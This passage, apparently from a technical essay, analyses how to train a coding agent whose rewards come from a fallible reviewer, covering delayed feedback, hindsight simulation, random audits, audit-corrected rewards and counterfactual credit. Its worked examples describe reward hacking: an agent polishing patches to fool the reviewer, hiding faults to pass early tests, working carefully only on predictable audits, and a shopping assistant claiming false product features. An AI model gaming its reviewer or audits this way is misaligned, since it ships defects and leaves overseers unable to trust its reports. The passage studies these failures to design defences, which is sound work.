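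Another common response to stale data is to use less of it. Ma and colleagues sample examples less often as they age, using a factor that shrinks exponentially, and this beat training on fresh data alone. Without the factor, favouring the old examples that had once seemed most informative made results consistently worse. But applying the same factor to corrections would undermine a clawback. If a correction's weight halved every week, a 30-day-old correction would count for only 5%, and polishing would still earn more than careful work. Careful work would earn more only if the half-life exceeded 14 days.

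### What delay costs in bandit problems

The theory of delayed feedback is more encouraging. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that when each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution,

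regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum of ΔᵢGᵢ over all options

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, on average, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of its outcomes outstanding at once.

If the coding agent writes 100 patches a day, at most about 3,000 outcomes are pending at any time. The probability that a patch is sound is 0.20 lower for polished work than for careful work, so the delay means losing at most 600 sound patches, however long training continues.

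The proof uses a queue of outcomes for each option. When an ordinary learning algorithm selects careful work, the system gives it the outcome of an earlier careful patch if one is in the queue. Otherwise, the system keeps producing careful patches until an outcome arrives. The algorithm therefore learns as if there were no delay, and the only loss comes from the extra patches written during the wait.

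Delay does much more harm if rewards can change arbitrarily over time, as they might if an opponent chose them, because it then multiplies the bound on regret instead of adding to it. For an algorithm whose regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, 3,000 outstanding outcomes raise the bound about 55-fold.

Joulani and colleagues had no matching lower bounds for bandit problems, so delay may slow learning less than their upper bounds suggest. The additive result also assumes finitely many options, outcomes drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and a delay unrelated to the outcome. The last assumption fails for code if developers give each reward as soon as they know the result. A defect can show up on the second day, but a patch counts as sound only after 30 days, so all the rewards given before then would be for defective patches. Waiting the full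 30 days for every patch fixes this.

The assumption about fixed distributions is harder to satisfy. A careful patch written 144 checkpoints ago isn't interchangeable with one written today, so training a language model requires the ratios described above instead of a simple queue. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to a learner that sees only which of two options someone preferred. This setting is closer to how people rate language models, but it doesn't solve the problem of a changing policy.

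### Simulating the consequences

A simulation can show an evaluator the likely consequences before the real outcome is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main test, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only a shopping assistant can see the specifications of the three products on offer. The customer talks to the assistant and then buys one product or none.

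With ordinary feedback, an evaluator rates the conversation as soon as the customer decides whether to buy. With hindsight feedback, a *world model* first simulates what happens next, including whether the product met the customer's need, and the evaluator then uses that information in its rating. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product was unsuitable, and up to 1, depending on the price, if it was suitable.

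Training a small Llama model on immediate ratings raised its average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71, much worse than if they had bought nothing. The model had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true score to 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the small model acted as its own world model.

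Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant, this time built on a newer Llama model, with 200 people.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The method works because the world model isn't given what the assistant told the customer. The world model's mistakes add error to the feedback, but the assistant can't cause them by being persuasive. Liang and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised evaluator, the error from cutting a simulation short shrinks exponentially the longer the simulation runs, as long as later consequences count for steadily less.

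Code is harder to simulate than shopping. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it may miss a hidden bug just as the reviewer did. A replay test would be more informative than asking a language model to imagine the result. Hindsight removes much of the incentive to mislead, but the final reward still depends on an evaluator's judgment, so the evaluator keeps its leverage. Customers who didn't buy anything also learned nothing further, so an assistant that wrongly talked people out of good purchases would escape correction, much as a reviewer does when it rejects sound work.

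### Early signs of the outcome

A *surrogate* is an early signal that stands in for the outcome. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) states the assumptions that make a surrogate safe to use. Once the signal is known, knowing which choice produced it must add no information about the outcome, and the relation between signal and outcome must not change.

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, show that the value of early signals depends on how they relate to the final outcome. Without early signals, regret over T choices among K options with a delay of d grows roughly as √((K + d)T). If each signal predicts the outcome with fixed probabilities, the number of possible signals replaces d whenever it is smaller. With two styles, 3,000 outstanding patches and a signal that records only whether a patch failed early, the expression becomes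 about 27 times smaller. If the relation can change arbitrarily, the signals don't improve the rate.

In the example, a reward for three days without a failure averages 0.92 for careful work and 0.84 for polished work, so the surrogate ranks the styles correctly. It is also fairly efficient, needing about 130 patches in each style to tell them apart. But this assumes that 40% of defects show up early in both styles, and training can change that share. The agent could learn to game the three-day test as it gamed the reviewer, for example by writing code that ignores errors and carries on, so that its faults stay hidden for longer. Polished work would earn more than careful work once fewer than 20% of its defects appeared within three days.

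The true outcomes still arrive, so developers can notice the change and refit the predictor, but by then the agent has trained against the old one for about 130 checkpoints. Combining many signals should make the predictor harder to exploit. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an industrial recommender system that predicts long-term results from more than 50 signals, updating the prediction and its uncertainty as each one arrives. Unlike a coding agent, the items a recommender chooses among don't train against its predictor, so the system's success is weak evidence that the method would work for such an agent.

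For code, an obvious early signal is whether anyone reverts a change, or undoes it after merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The target rewarded developers for getting changes accepted, but they don't seem to have met it by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

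The absence of a revert is weak evidence that a change is sound, because a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to the change and undoes the change instead of fixing the fault. He and colleagues warn that revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The share of pull requests with any human review also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out a slower decline.

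Suppose the coding agent earns 1 for a patch that ships and that nobody reverts, and that people revert a share r of the defective patches that ship. Careful work earns 0.76 − 0.04r and polished work earns 0.82 − 0.28r. Polished work still earns more if people revert less than a quarter of the defective patches that ship, and we can't calculate that share from the number of reverts alone.

### How long to wait

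In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) ask when an employer should pay for work whose consequences emerge slowly. Waiting never leaves the employer less informed, because the employer can always ignore what arrives later. But employees are more impatient than employers and may need steady income, so deferred pay has to be higher.

The 2019 working paper makes this precise. Let p be the chance of a clean record at time t if the employee takes care, and q the chance if the employee doesn't. When a clean record is the best evidence of care, its informativeness is I(t) = 1 − q/p. If the employee is indifferent to risk, can't be fined and would take the job anyway, the employer should pay only for a clean record, at an expected cost of

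k × e^(Δr × t) / I(t)

where k is the extra effort that care requires and Δr is the difference between the two discount rates. The best date to pay comes when informativeness stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of impatience.

Suppose half of all defects show up within a week and the rest by day 30. After a week, 90% of careful patches and 80% of polished ones still have a clean record, so I is 0.11. By day 30, those shares fall to 80% and 60%, and I rises to 0.25. Before allowing for impatience, the expected pay needed to make care worthwhile falls from 9k to 4k. Waiting until day 30 is cheaper than paying after a week unless the employee's discount rate exceeds the employer's by more than about 3.5 percentage points a day.

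A trained model has no bills or competing job offers, so developers don't need to compensate it for waiting. This theory therefore implies that they should withhold rewards until no more information is coming. It also gives them little reason to reward a model early, since early payments serve mainly to persuade an employee to accept the job. The only reason to reward a model early is to speed up learning, but if the reward is based on v, the model learns the wrong behavior faster.

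Waiting still has a disadvantage for the developers, and it is larger than it would be with an employee. An employee who knows that a bonus depends on results at day 30 can work carefully from the first day, but a model that learns only from past rewards doesn't start to change until the first outcomes arrive. At 100 patches a day, an agent that polishes everything would write 3,000 patches in those 30 days. About 1,200 of them would be defective, compared with 600 if it had worked carefully.

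## Random audits and the rate they need

Developers can find out whether a patch is sound without waiting 30 days by having someone they trust audit it now, such as an engineer who reads the code closely and replays real traffic through it. An audit works on rejected patches as well as accepted ones. But it takes far more effort than a review, so developers can usually audit only a random share of patches. This share is the audit rate, written ρ here (the previous section used ρ for a ratio of probabilities).

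Developers can use audits to deter bad work, by continuing to reward the agent for the verifier's acceptance and penalizing it for any defects the auditor finds. Or they can use audits to correct the reward, so that its average equals the true outcome.

### Fining the defects that audits find

Suppose the coding agent earns 1 for every accepted patch, an auditor checks a random share ρ of accepted patches, and the agent loses F for each defect found. The average rewards are

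- careful: 0.76 − 0.04ρF
- polished: 0.82 − 0.28ρF

Careful work earns more once the audit rate times the fine, ρF, exceeds 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. The fine must therefore be above 5 at a 5% audit rate and above 25 at a 1% rate.

A large fine can make up for a low audit rate on average, but a learning agent is rarely fined. At a 5% audit rate, an agent that polishes every patch receives an average of 1.4 fines per 100 patches. A training batch of 64 polished patches has a 41% chance of containing no fines, and in those batches polishing looks successful.

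Fines near the threshold also leave the reviewer with most of its leverage. In the earlier example, the reviewer rejects good patches when the agent refuses a demand, and an agent rewarded for acceptance alone gives up as much as 10.9 percentage points of soundness. When ρF is 0.25, the agent still gives up as much as 10 points. When ρF is 1, an accepted defective patch earns nothing on average, so the average reward equals v × y and the agent gives up at most 8 points.

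Higher fines reduce this leverage further but discourage the agent from attempting hard tasks. If only one patch in five is sound and the reviewer is as strict as it is with careful work, the average reward is 0.34 − 0.16ρF. This is negative once ρF exceeds about 2.1, so the agent would do better to submit nothing, much as Composer learned to put off risky edits.

### Correcting the verdict

To remove the verdict's influence altogether, the auditor must sample rejected patches as well. Let A be 1 if the auditor checks a patch and 0 if not. The *audit-corrected reward* is

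v + (A/ρ)(y − v)

An unaudited patch earns its verdict. An audited patch earns its verdict plus the verdict's error, scaled up by 1/ρ to stand in for the errors nobody checked. For a given patch and verdict, the average over the random draw is

(1 − ρ)v + ρ[v + (y − v)/ρ] = v + (y − v) = y

The verdict cancels, so flipping it doesn't change the expected reward. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to the reviewer's error instead of the outcome. The verdict is only a *control variate*, a quantity that is easy to obtain and can lower an estimate's variance without changing its mean.

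How much it helps depends on how often the verdict is wrong. The variance of the corrected reward is

Var(y) + (1/ρ − 1) × P(v ≠ y)

The reviewer is wrong about 12% of careful patches and 34% of polished ones. At a 10% audit rate, the variance of the reward is 0.16 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.24 for careful patches and 0.24 + 9 × 0.34 = 3.30 for polished ones. The table compares these variances with those when every outcome is known and those of the reward (A/ρ)y, which does not use the verdict and is zero for every unaudited patch.

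| Reward | Variance, careful | Variance, polished | Patches needed in each style |
|---|---|---|---|
| y for every patch | 0.16 | 0.24 | 40 |
| v + (A/ρ)(y − v), ρ = 10% | 1.24 | 3.30 | 454 |
| (A/ρ)y, ρ = 10% | 7.36 | 5.64 | 1,300 |

The comparison with 1,300 makes the verdict look more useful than it is, because most of that noise comes from scoring unaudited patches as zero. Developers could instead leave unaudited patches out of training, which is safe when the audits are random, unlike leaving out rejected patches. They would then need about 400 patches in each style to get the required 40 audited ones. The raw verdict therefore does slightly worse than using no verdict in this example, because it is so often wrong about polished patches.

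The outcome that the verdict predicts is a better control variate. If the agent polishes half its patches, about 80% of accepted patches and 33% of rejected ones are sound. Replacing v in the formula with 0.80 for accepted patches and 0.33 for rejected ones leaves the average reward at y and reduces the number of patches needed to about 354. If the reviewer were as strict with polished work as with careful work, using the raw verdict would reduce that number further, to 274.

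Lowering the audit rate hardly changes the number of audits the developers need. With the audit-corrected reward, they need about 46 audits in each style at a 5% rate, 45 at 10%, and 40 when they audit everything. The rate mainly determines how long learning takes. At 100 patches a day, split evenly between the styles, the developers can tell the styles apart in about nine days at a 10% rate and about three months at a 1% rate.

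The reviewer can still slow this down. At a 10% audit rate, developers would need 1,300 patches in each style if the reviewer rejected everything, and 1,840 if it got every verdict wrong. That is the worst it can do, since its verdicts don't affect which patches the auditor checks.

### Why clipping breaks the correction

Capping large rewards distorts this correction, as it did the weighted rewards for randomly released patches. At a 10% audit rate, an accepted defective patch earns 1 if nobody audits it and 1 − 10 = −9 if somebody does. The average is

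0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0

If the system clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the average becomes

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A defective patch that gets past the reviewer now earns almost as much as a sound one. A rejected sound patch should earn 1 on average but earns only 0.1, because clipping reduces its occasional reward from 10 to 1. Careful work averages 0.76 and polished work 0.77, so the agent learns to polish even though the auditor made no mistakes. Careful work would earn more only if the clipping limits were wider than about ±1.4.

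The same limits weaken deterrence. An audited defect can't earn less than −1, so the largest effective fine is 2, and developers need an audit rate above 12.5% for careful work to earn more on average than careless work.

Dividing every reward by 10 avoids the problem. The rewards then run from −0.9 to 1, which fits within the limits and keeps their proportions.

GRPO can undo the correction even without clipping. Suppose an audit finds a defect in one of a group's eight accepted patches, so the rewards are −9 and seven 1s. After GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, the defective patch scores −2.65, the same as if its reward had been −1. The division removes the weight that was meant to represent the unaudited patches, so developers need to leave out the division or apply the correction separately.

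### What a log of verdicts can't show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that looking for signs of gaming in the verdicts themselves, which would take fewer resources than auditing, can't work in general. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on the results of an automatic check. Their analysis assumes that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer.

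They compare two possible worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The worker, the verifier and all the random draws are the same in both. Since training uses only the verdicts, every step produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both worlds, so the complete training records are identical. An alarm based on those records would therefore go off equally often whether or not any accepted answers were wrong. In the worked example, the reviewer accepts 82 of every 100 polished patches, and the log of verdicts would look the same if all 82 were sound.

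Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell from the training record which ones. The proof swaps the labels on the accepted answers, so that correct ones become wrong and wrong ones become correct, and the training record again stays the same. Any guess about a particular answer is right under one labeling and wrong under the other, so the chance of error is at least 50% under at least one of them.

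The swap also means that no update is guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer, because an update that does so in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other. This applies to common safeguards such as penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior, because the penalty depends only on the model, not on which answers are correct.

These results rule out guarantees, but some monitors may still be useful. Developers usually know something about how an answer's content relates to its correctness. For example, they know that code that deletes its own tests is suspect. Such knowledge can exclude one of the two worlds, but it has to come from a source other than the verdicts.

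### Auditing a quarter of accepted answers

Moya and colleagues use audits to supply the missing information. Their method, projected audit correction, adjusts the model's update instead of its reward:

1. The model answers a batch of problems, and the verifier accepts or rejects each answer.
2. An auditor checks each accepted answer with probability ρ.
3. The system estimates which change to the model's weights would most increase accepted wrong answers, giving each one the audit finds a weight of 1/ρ.
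4. It removes the part of this change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
5. It makes the ordinary training update, then moves the weights in the opposite direction to what remains.

Step 4 is the projection. If the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate and the verifier never rejects correct answers, then reducing the number of accepted wrong answers must increase the number of correct ones by the same amount. Without steps 4 and 5, subtracting the estimate from the gradient of the average verdict would be equivalent to training on the audit-corrected reward while auditing only accepted answers.

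The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace six digits according to a table to produce a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and at least one wrong digit before them, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Training lasted 20 rounds and produced 320 answers per run. The results below are averages over five runs.

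| Method | Audit rate | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO on verdicts alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

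Training on verdicts alone raised acceptance to 99.4% while nearly eliminating correct answers. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers prevented this and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection sped up learning (85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without it) but didn't improve the final result.

So few audits were probably enough because the task is simple. The main trick was copying the hint, so catching one copied answer taught the model about nearly all of them. The correction was also strong, with each correcting step at least as large as the ordinary update. A coding agent can hide defects in many ways, and 72 audits might never find some of them.

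Which answers are audited matters as well as how many. In simulations where the auditor could check only a fixed set of answers, wrong answers stayed common when that set was small. Random audits give every accepted answer some chance of being checked. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that can never be audited, or cases where the auditor makes systematic errors.

Auditing only accepted answers would also miss errors in the worked example, because its reviewer rejects sound patches. An audit-corrected reward that skipped rejected patches would average v × y, which would still train the agent not to rewrite old modules.

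### Correcting from measured error rates

Developers could instead measure the verifier's error rates once and adjust every later verdict. Using the verifier's acceptance rates for sound work, a, and defective work, f, Cai and colleagues replace the verdict with

(v − f)/(a − f)

They call this the backward correction, and its average is y if a and f are the same for all work of a given quality. With the rates for careful patches, 0.9 and 0.2, an accepted patch earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. Careful work then averages (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.80, which is correct. But polished work averages (0.82 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.89, although only 60% of it is sound. The correction widens polished work's advantage over careful work from 0.06 to 0.09.

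More accurate average rates wouldn't help, because as long as a is larger than f, this formula gives a higher reward to whichever style has the higher acceptance rate. Ranking the styles correctly would require a separate f for polished work, which means knowing in advance what kind of work fools the reviewer.

The forward correction uses only the false rejection rate. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of sound work, an accepted answer gets a weight of 0.1 and a rejected answer gets −0.9. This correction avoids dividing by a − f, which magnifies noise when the verifier is poor. In tests with deliberately wrong estimates of the error rates, the forward correction's performance barely changed, while the backward correction's got worse when the estimates were too high.

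To estimate false rejections during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They updated the estimate at every step, giving more weight to recent results. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 31.6% with the checker alone to 33.7% with both these appeals and the forward correction. With the appeals but not the correction, accuracy was 30.1%.

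Both corrections only shift or stretch the verdict, so they don't change which answers earn more on average. The gain must come from how they change the size and sign of individual updates. GRPO's usual normalization would erase that difference, so the researchers bypassed it. They also tested a checker whose false rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Accuracy was 17.6% without a correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. This shows that the method can work when errors are uneven, but the errors in this test weren't designed to reward a trick.

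The measurements go out of date as the worker changes. The reviewer accepts 20% of the coding agent's defective patches while the agent works carefully, 29% once a tenth of its patches are polished, and 70% when all of them are. Continual re-estimation would track this rise, but it would still apply the same correction to careful and polished patches. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how closely the verifier's errors are tied to the features that training is changing, and in this example they are tied very closely.

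*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) examines the same problem when one judge scores several agents. It cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is. In the paper's simulated comparison of four agents, correcting the judge's scores with its exact average error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and one agent's success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points on average. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points.

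Measuring error rates separately for each kind of run takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 labeled runs, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when they audited a random 12% of each agent's runs. Their audit estimate has the same form as the audit-corrected reward, with a predicted outcome in place of v. It stays unbiased even if the prediction is poor, as long as the prediction for a run doesn't use that run's audit.

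### What to pay when nobody checks

A simpler scheme pays according to the audit result when there is an audit and pays a fixed amount otherwise. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this scheme for students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar. A teaching assistant grades a random share of the essays, and these trusted grades may be noisy but must be unbiased.

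The obvious way to use the remaining essays is to reward students for agreeing with one another. The difficulty is that they can also agree by all judging essays on length. A student who starts reading carefully then loses the reward for agreement, so the checks have to compensate for that loss as well as for the effort. With fixed pay, the other students' behavior doesn't matter. Careful reading is worthwhile once the checking rate exceeds

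the cost of reading carefully ÷ the extra reward it earns when checked

Gao and colleagues prove that fixed pay never needs more checks than a mixture of checks and peer agreement, under one condition. Judging by superficial features must be a stable and better-paid strategy when peer agreement is used alone, without checks, and effort costs nothing. Under natural conditions, the result covers every mechanism they knew of that works without detailed knowledge of the graders' information. Fixed pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes careful, honest grading each student's best choice whatever the others do, while the mixture aims only to make honesty the outcome that students prefer as a group.

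The theorem is about graders, but the coding agent's choice is similar if the reviewer's verdict replaces agreement with peers. Suppose careful work reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 per patch, perhaps because the developers penalize long reasoning. If audited patches earn y and all others earn a constant, careful work has an advantage of 0.20ρ − 0.01, which is positive when the audit rate ρ is above 5%. If unaudited patches earn v instead, the advantage is 0.26ρ − 0.07, and the rate must be above 27%. The audit-corrected reward can include the verdict without raising the required audit rate only because it weights each audited error by 1/ρ.

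Gao and colleagues assume that rewards are free to hand out, like grades or points, which suits a trained model well. They also assume that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what the student reports, which rules out auditing suspicious cases more often.

### Where to send the auditors

Audits are most useful where the verifier is most often wrong. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, consider a manager choosing among versions of a customer-service system. A language model scores every case, and a person audits some of them, which costs perhaps 20 times as much per case. Their estimate adds the audited errors, weighted to account for the chance of an audit, to the model's scores. They prove that, for a fixed budget, the best audit rate for each kind of case is proportional to the square root of the model's average squared error on that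 kind of case.

Suppose half the patches are careful and half are polished, the average audit rate is 10%, and the auditor can recognize polish. The reviewer misjudges 5% of accepted careful patches, 34% of accepted polished ones, and 33% of rejected patches in either style. The rule audits about 5% of accepted careful patches and 13% of all others. This lowers the number of patches needed in each style from 454 to about 395.

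The saving can be larger when errors are more concentrated. In simulations by Ao and colleagues, targeted audits cut the total cost by about half compared with uniform audits. On a support-ticket sorting task, their method chose the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by 90%. Ameur and colleagues found much less to gain from targeting, since uniform audits gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the ideal allocation did.

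When some cases are audited more often than others, the results must be weighted to correct for the difference. If developers audited 20% of rejected careful patches and 5% of accepted ones, and averaged the results without weighting them, careful work would appear to be 60% sound instead of 80%. Ao and colleagues prove that such an average can stay wrong no matter how many audits there are. They also require a minimum audit rate for every kind of case, which avoids the huge weights that caused problems for Stripe.

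With the correct weights, an agent gains nothing on average by making its patches look like the kind auditors rarely check, because a lower audit rate comes with a proportionally larger correction. A fixed fine lacks this protection. A fine of 5 deters polishing when the audit rate is above 5%, but not if the agent disguises its patches well enough to lower the rate to 2%.

Audits also take time. Ao and colleagues show that late results don't make their method less reliable or more expensive, and delay the decision by no more than the length of the longest audit. But the systems they compare stay the same while the manager waits, and a coding agent in training keeps changing.

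### Auditor error, foreseeable audits and commitment

An audit-corrected reward averages the auditor's reports, so its accuracy depends on the auditor's. Random mistakes do limited harm. If the auditor misjudges 10% of patches regardless of style, careful work averages 0.74 and polished work 0.58, so the agent still learns to favor careful work, only more slowly. But if the auditor catches every defect in careful work and misses more than half of those in polished work, polished work earns more again. Hiding the patch's description and the reviewer's verdict from the auditor should make the auditor's errors less like the reviewer's.

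Random audits also transfer the reviewer's influence over the agent to the auditor. At a 10% audit rate, the auditor's decision on a single patch changes that patch's reward by 10. An auditor with unusual preferences could therefore teach them to the agent, as a reviewer could, which is a reason to assign audits at random among several people.

The agent must also be unable to predict which patches will be audited. Suppose the auditor checks every tenth patch and the agent learns the pattern. It would work carefully on those patches and polish the rest. The auditor would find 80% of the checked patches sound, although only 62% of all the agent's patches were, and the audit-corrected reward would average 0.85. Developers can prevent this by making the random draw after the agent submits its patch. They can still base the audit rate on past results, as long as the agent can't tell which patches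 the draw will select.

Finally, developers have to keep auditing after the audits seem to have worked. Once the agent works carefully, a 5% audit of accepted patches finds a defect only about once in every 500 patches the agent writes, so the auditors' time may seem wasted. But if the audits stop and the agent's reward goes back to v, polishing once again earns 0.06 more reward per patch. The possibility that audits could resume might keep an employee careful, but it doesn't affect a model that learns only from past rewards.

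Auditing less often than planned without updating the reward formula causes a similar problem. If the developers plan to audit 10% of patches but their engineers manage only 5%, and the formula still uses 10%, the audits correct only half of the reviewer's error on average. Careful work still earns more than polished work, 0.78 against 0.71, but the reviewer regains half its influence on the reward.

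Developers may also be tempted to stop auditing as soon as the results look convincing. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 audits each, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every audit. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the series. Intervals designed for repeated checking contained it at every check in 99.5% of the series, but they were wider, so developers who want to be free to stop at any time will usually need to audit more cases before the results are precise enough.

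## Counterfactual credit for each agent's contribution

An audit can establish whether a patch is sound, but not which agents made it sound. Counterfactual credit addresses this by comparing the team's result with the result it would have got if one agent's contribution had been replaced with a substitute.

Counterfactual credit removes much of the noise that other agents add to an agent's reward. Whether it also removes the verifier's influence depends on what counts as the team's result. If the result is the verdict, an agent earns credit for anything that makes acceptance more likely, including polish.

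### Difference rewards

The idea is older than language models. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked how to reward many learning programs so that together they maximize a single overall score, G. They recommended what researchers now call a *difference reward*:

G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with this agent's replaced by a default)

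The agent can't affect the second term, so any change in its behavior that raises its difference reward raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of the variation caused by the other agents. Wolpert and Tumer compare rewarding every agent with G to giving employees stock options, which work better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can hardly see their own effect on the share price.

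In the earlier example of five agents sharing the result of a release that needs all their patches to be sound, it takes about 242 releases of each kind to tell whether one of them is polishing. Suppose the developers can find out whether the release would have worked without that agent's patch. Its difference reward is then −1 if its patch was the only defective one and 0 otherwise, which averages −0.08 for careful work and −0.16 for polished work. The gap is still 8 points, but the reward varies less, so about 127 releases of each kind are enough. When the agent polishes, the average rewards of its careful colleagues change by only 2 points, instead of falling by 8.

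The choice of default matters too. Wolpert and Tumer found that a default close to the agent's average action almost always gave better results than removing the agent, which yields what they call the Wonderful Life Utility. In the example, comparing the agent's patch with the average of its possible patches, half of which are polished, reduces the number of releases needed to about 101.

Comparing against the exact average is circular, because the average depends on how often the agent chooses each action, and changing the agent's reward changes those frequencies.

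### Predicting the alternatives

A difference reward also requires knowing what the result would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. Developers can get this from a simulator, but they have to run an extra simulation for each agent and choose the default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) avoids both requirements with a method called COMA.

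COMA trains a *critic*, a network that sees the whole situation and every agent's action and predicts the team's eventual reward, Q. An agent's credit is

Q(its action) − the sum, over all its possible actions, of (the chance of choosing that action) × Q(that action)

with the other agents' actions held fixed. If the coding agent polishes half its patches and the critic has learned their true outcomes, the average is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. Careful work therefore gets a credit of 0.10 and polished work −0.10.

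Wolpert and Tumer had trouble with this same average because it changes with the policy. COMA uses it as a baseline, so those changes don't bias the update.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the computer game StarCraft, where it did significantly better on average than other methods that train agents with a critic. Each unit chose from a fixed list of actions, so the critic could score them all at once. A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages for a critic to score them all.

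### Running the alternatives

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, run a sample of alternative messages instead of predicting their value. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 works and found that this method, C3, was the only one that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages. It works like this:

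1. The team completes a task, and the system records everything that each agent reads and writes.
2. The system returns to the point just before one agent wrote a message.
3. The agent's current policy writes n alternative messages from exactly the same context.
4. The system inserts each alternative in turn and lets the later agents finish the task, usually several times, since their responses vary.
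5. The credit for an alternative is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

For example, suppose four alternative patches lead to average rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The best patch gets a credit of 1 − (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, and the worst gets −0.33.

Apart from sampling noise, this credit is exact if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. The record must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next, and the system must restore them before each replay. The system can redraw the value of a random component from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. If the system neither records nor redraws something relevant, the credit can be biased.

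To replay a coding agent's work, the developers would have to restore the files, the package versions and anything the reviewer remembers from earlier patches. They could do this with a saved copy of the whole environment, unless the patch depends on an outside service that has since changed. They also can't replay 30 days of real use, so a replay has to end in a substitute for the outcome, such as an audit or a test on recorded traffic.

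If the developers divide B runs equally among n alternatives, the sampling noise in each alternative's credit has a variance of

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the final reward once the message is fixed. Suppose the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so that σ² = 0.25. With four alternatives and 16 runs, the variance is 0.25 × 16/(16 × 3) = 0.083, for a standard deviation of 0.29. That is larger than the 20-point difference in soundness between careful and polished work. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.10 would take about 133 runs for this one decision. Training can cope with noisier credit because it averages over many tasks, but a single credit says little about a single patch.

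The noise formula doesn't include the number of agents. In tests on six pipelines with two to 10 decisions, the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted value. Long pipelines are still a problem because an early message often makes little difference to the final reward. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each decision in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the opening message, the average rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents but only 0.01 with 10. The first of the 10 agents only restated the problem, so the alternatives barely differed in their effect on the reward.

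### How accurate the credit is, and what it adds to training

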